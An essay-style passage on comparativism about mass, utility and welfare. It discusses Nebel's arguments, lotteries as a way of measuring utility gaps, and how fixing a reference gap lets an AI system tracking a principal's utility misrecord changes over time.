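Comparativists can, for example, try to rewrite the laws of physics using only relations between masses, or reply that the two worlds differ in the strength of gravity and not in mass. *The Π-Theorem as a Guide to Quantity Symmetries* accepts that the escaping projectile case defeats Dasgupta's original argument, but maintains that comparativists can repair the argument.

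Tricard raises a different problem for comparativists. If mass relations are basic, and their structure consists only of their order and the way they multiply, then squaring every ratio preserves that structure. For example, 2 × 3 = 6 becomes 4 × 9 = 36. By the comparativists' own reasoning, a world in which one object is twice as massive as another should be the same as a world in which it is four times as massive. They can't accept this, because objects in the two worlds would move differently.

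Comparativists about utility can answer this puzzle if lotteries measure the gaps. With utilities of (0, 1, 4), the gap from A to B is 1/4 of the gap from A to C, so the principal is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 25% chance of C and otherwise A. Squaring the ratio would lower that chance to about 6%, and her choices would reveal the difference. Doubling every gap would leave the chance at 25% and her choices unchanged.

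### Comparativism about welfare

Nebel considers what follows if comparativism is true of welfare. A uniform doubling of welfare would then not be a distinct possibility, so Sen's distinction would have nothing to distinguish. Nebel gives several reasons to resist this conclusion.

Physicists know the laws of motion well enough to work out which changes would be undetectable, whereas people disagree about the laws of ethics. Suppose it matters morally whether people are above some level of welfare. Doubling everyone's welfare could then change which of two outcomes is better, and a confident judgement about which is better would be evidence about how well off people are.

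Nebel also argues that two possibilities can differ even if we can't tell them apart. We can't rule out that an evil demon is producing all our experiences, but a world with such a demon would differ from a world without one. And even if welfare couldn't have been double what it is, we might not know how high it is. Similarly, someone who knows no chemistry can't rule out that water is something other than H₂O, although it couldn't have been anything else. A rule for ranking outcomes may therefore need to cover both a given level of welfare and its double.

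The reply about moral laws helps less with a learned utility. When a cost is fixed, doubling the utility can change what an AI system does, much as doubling the masses changes the projectile's path when the gravitational constant is fixed. But the developer chose the cost, so the system's behaviour is not evidence of how much is at stake for the principal. If the developer has no reason to think that a particular cost is right, the system's choices can't show that the principal's welfare has doubled.

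In practice, comparativism threatens the welfare test less than it first appears to, because comparativists deny only that everything could double. If one principal's stakes double while other people's stay the same, the ratio between hers and theirs changes. If her stakes double between March and April, her April stakes are twice her March stakes. A comparativist can accept both changes as real if it makes sense to compare welfare between people and between times.

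Comparing utility between times is hard to justify when the principal's preferences have also changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* points out that Harsanyi's notion of welfare assumes we can compare a person's judgements of utility before and after such a change. With few exceptions, early economists avoided the problem by not analysing preference changes. Many believed that people's preferences don't ultimately change, and that modelling such changes would be mathematically counterproductive even if they occurred.

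### Fixing the unit with a reference gap

A natural way to make comparisons over time is to define the size of one gap in the principal's utility as 1. The developer then states every loss in that unit. If the reference is the gap from A to B and that gap never changes, the system will correctly record any real change in the other gaps.

But the reference gap may change too. Suppose the gap from A to B really doubles and the gap from B to C stays the same, so that (0, 1, 4) becomes (0, 2, 5) in the original unit. The system still sets the gap from A to B to 1, so it divides every value by 2 and records (0, 1, 2.5).

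| | A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| After the change, in the original unit | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| After the change, as recorded | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The gap that doubled appears unchanged, and the gap between B and C, which did not change, appears to have halved. Suppose securing C instead of B means a loss of 2 for the developer, in the original unit. Before the change, the system would have secured C, since the gain was 3. Afterwards it compares the loss of 2 with a recorded gain of 1.5 and does not secure C, although the improvement from B to C is worth as much to the principal as before.

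The principal's choices show that something has changed. She used to be indifferent between B and a 25% chance of C, with A otherwise, and the chance is now 40%. But it would also be 40% if the gap from A to B had stayed the same and the gap from B to C had really halved. In that case the recorded numbers would be correct, and the system would be right to refuse. Her choices fit both explanations equally well, so picking a reference gap means choosing between them by convention.

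A reference gap doesn't help when every stake doubles. The true utilities become (0, 2, 8), but the system divides them by 2 and records (0, 1, 4) as before. The assistant that rescaled its principal's utilities every month had the same problem, and replacing the full range with a smaller reference gap doesn't solve it.

Physical standards can drift too. Until May 2019, the kilogram was the mass of a particular metal cylinder, so if the cylinder had lost some of its mass, every other object would have become heavier in kilograms. Scientists then redefined the kilogram in terms of constants of nature, but nobody knows of a constant that would fix a unit of welfare in the same way.

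Population ethicists use a similar device to fix the zero point. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson require zero to stand for a life that is neutral in some sense, and exclude utility functions that don't fit. Nebel objects that it is unclear how this differs from assuming that welfare has a more informative scale. The same objection applies to a reference gap. Within a single month, writing the gap from A to B as 1 is only a convention, but using it to compare March with April assumes that the gap is worth the same to the principal in both months.

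Using several reference gaps makes the method more reliable. Suppose the system tracks ten gaps, and one of them doubles relative to the other nine, whose ratios to one another stay the same. Either that gap has doubled or the other nine have halved. The first explanation is usually more likely, since it requires only one change. But a serious illness could halve the importance of nine everyday matters and leave the value of pain relief unchanged. The system would need information about the illness to recognise this, because comparing the ten gaps can't distinguish the two explanations.
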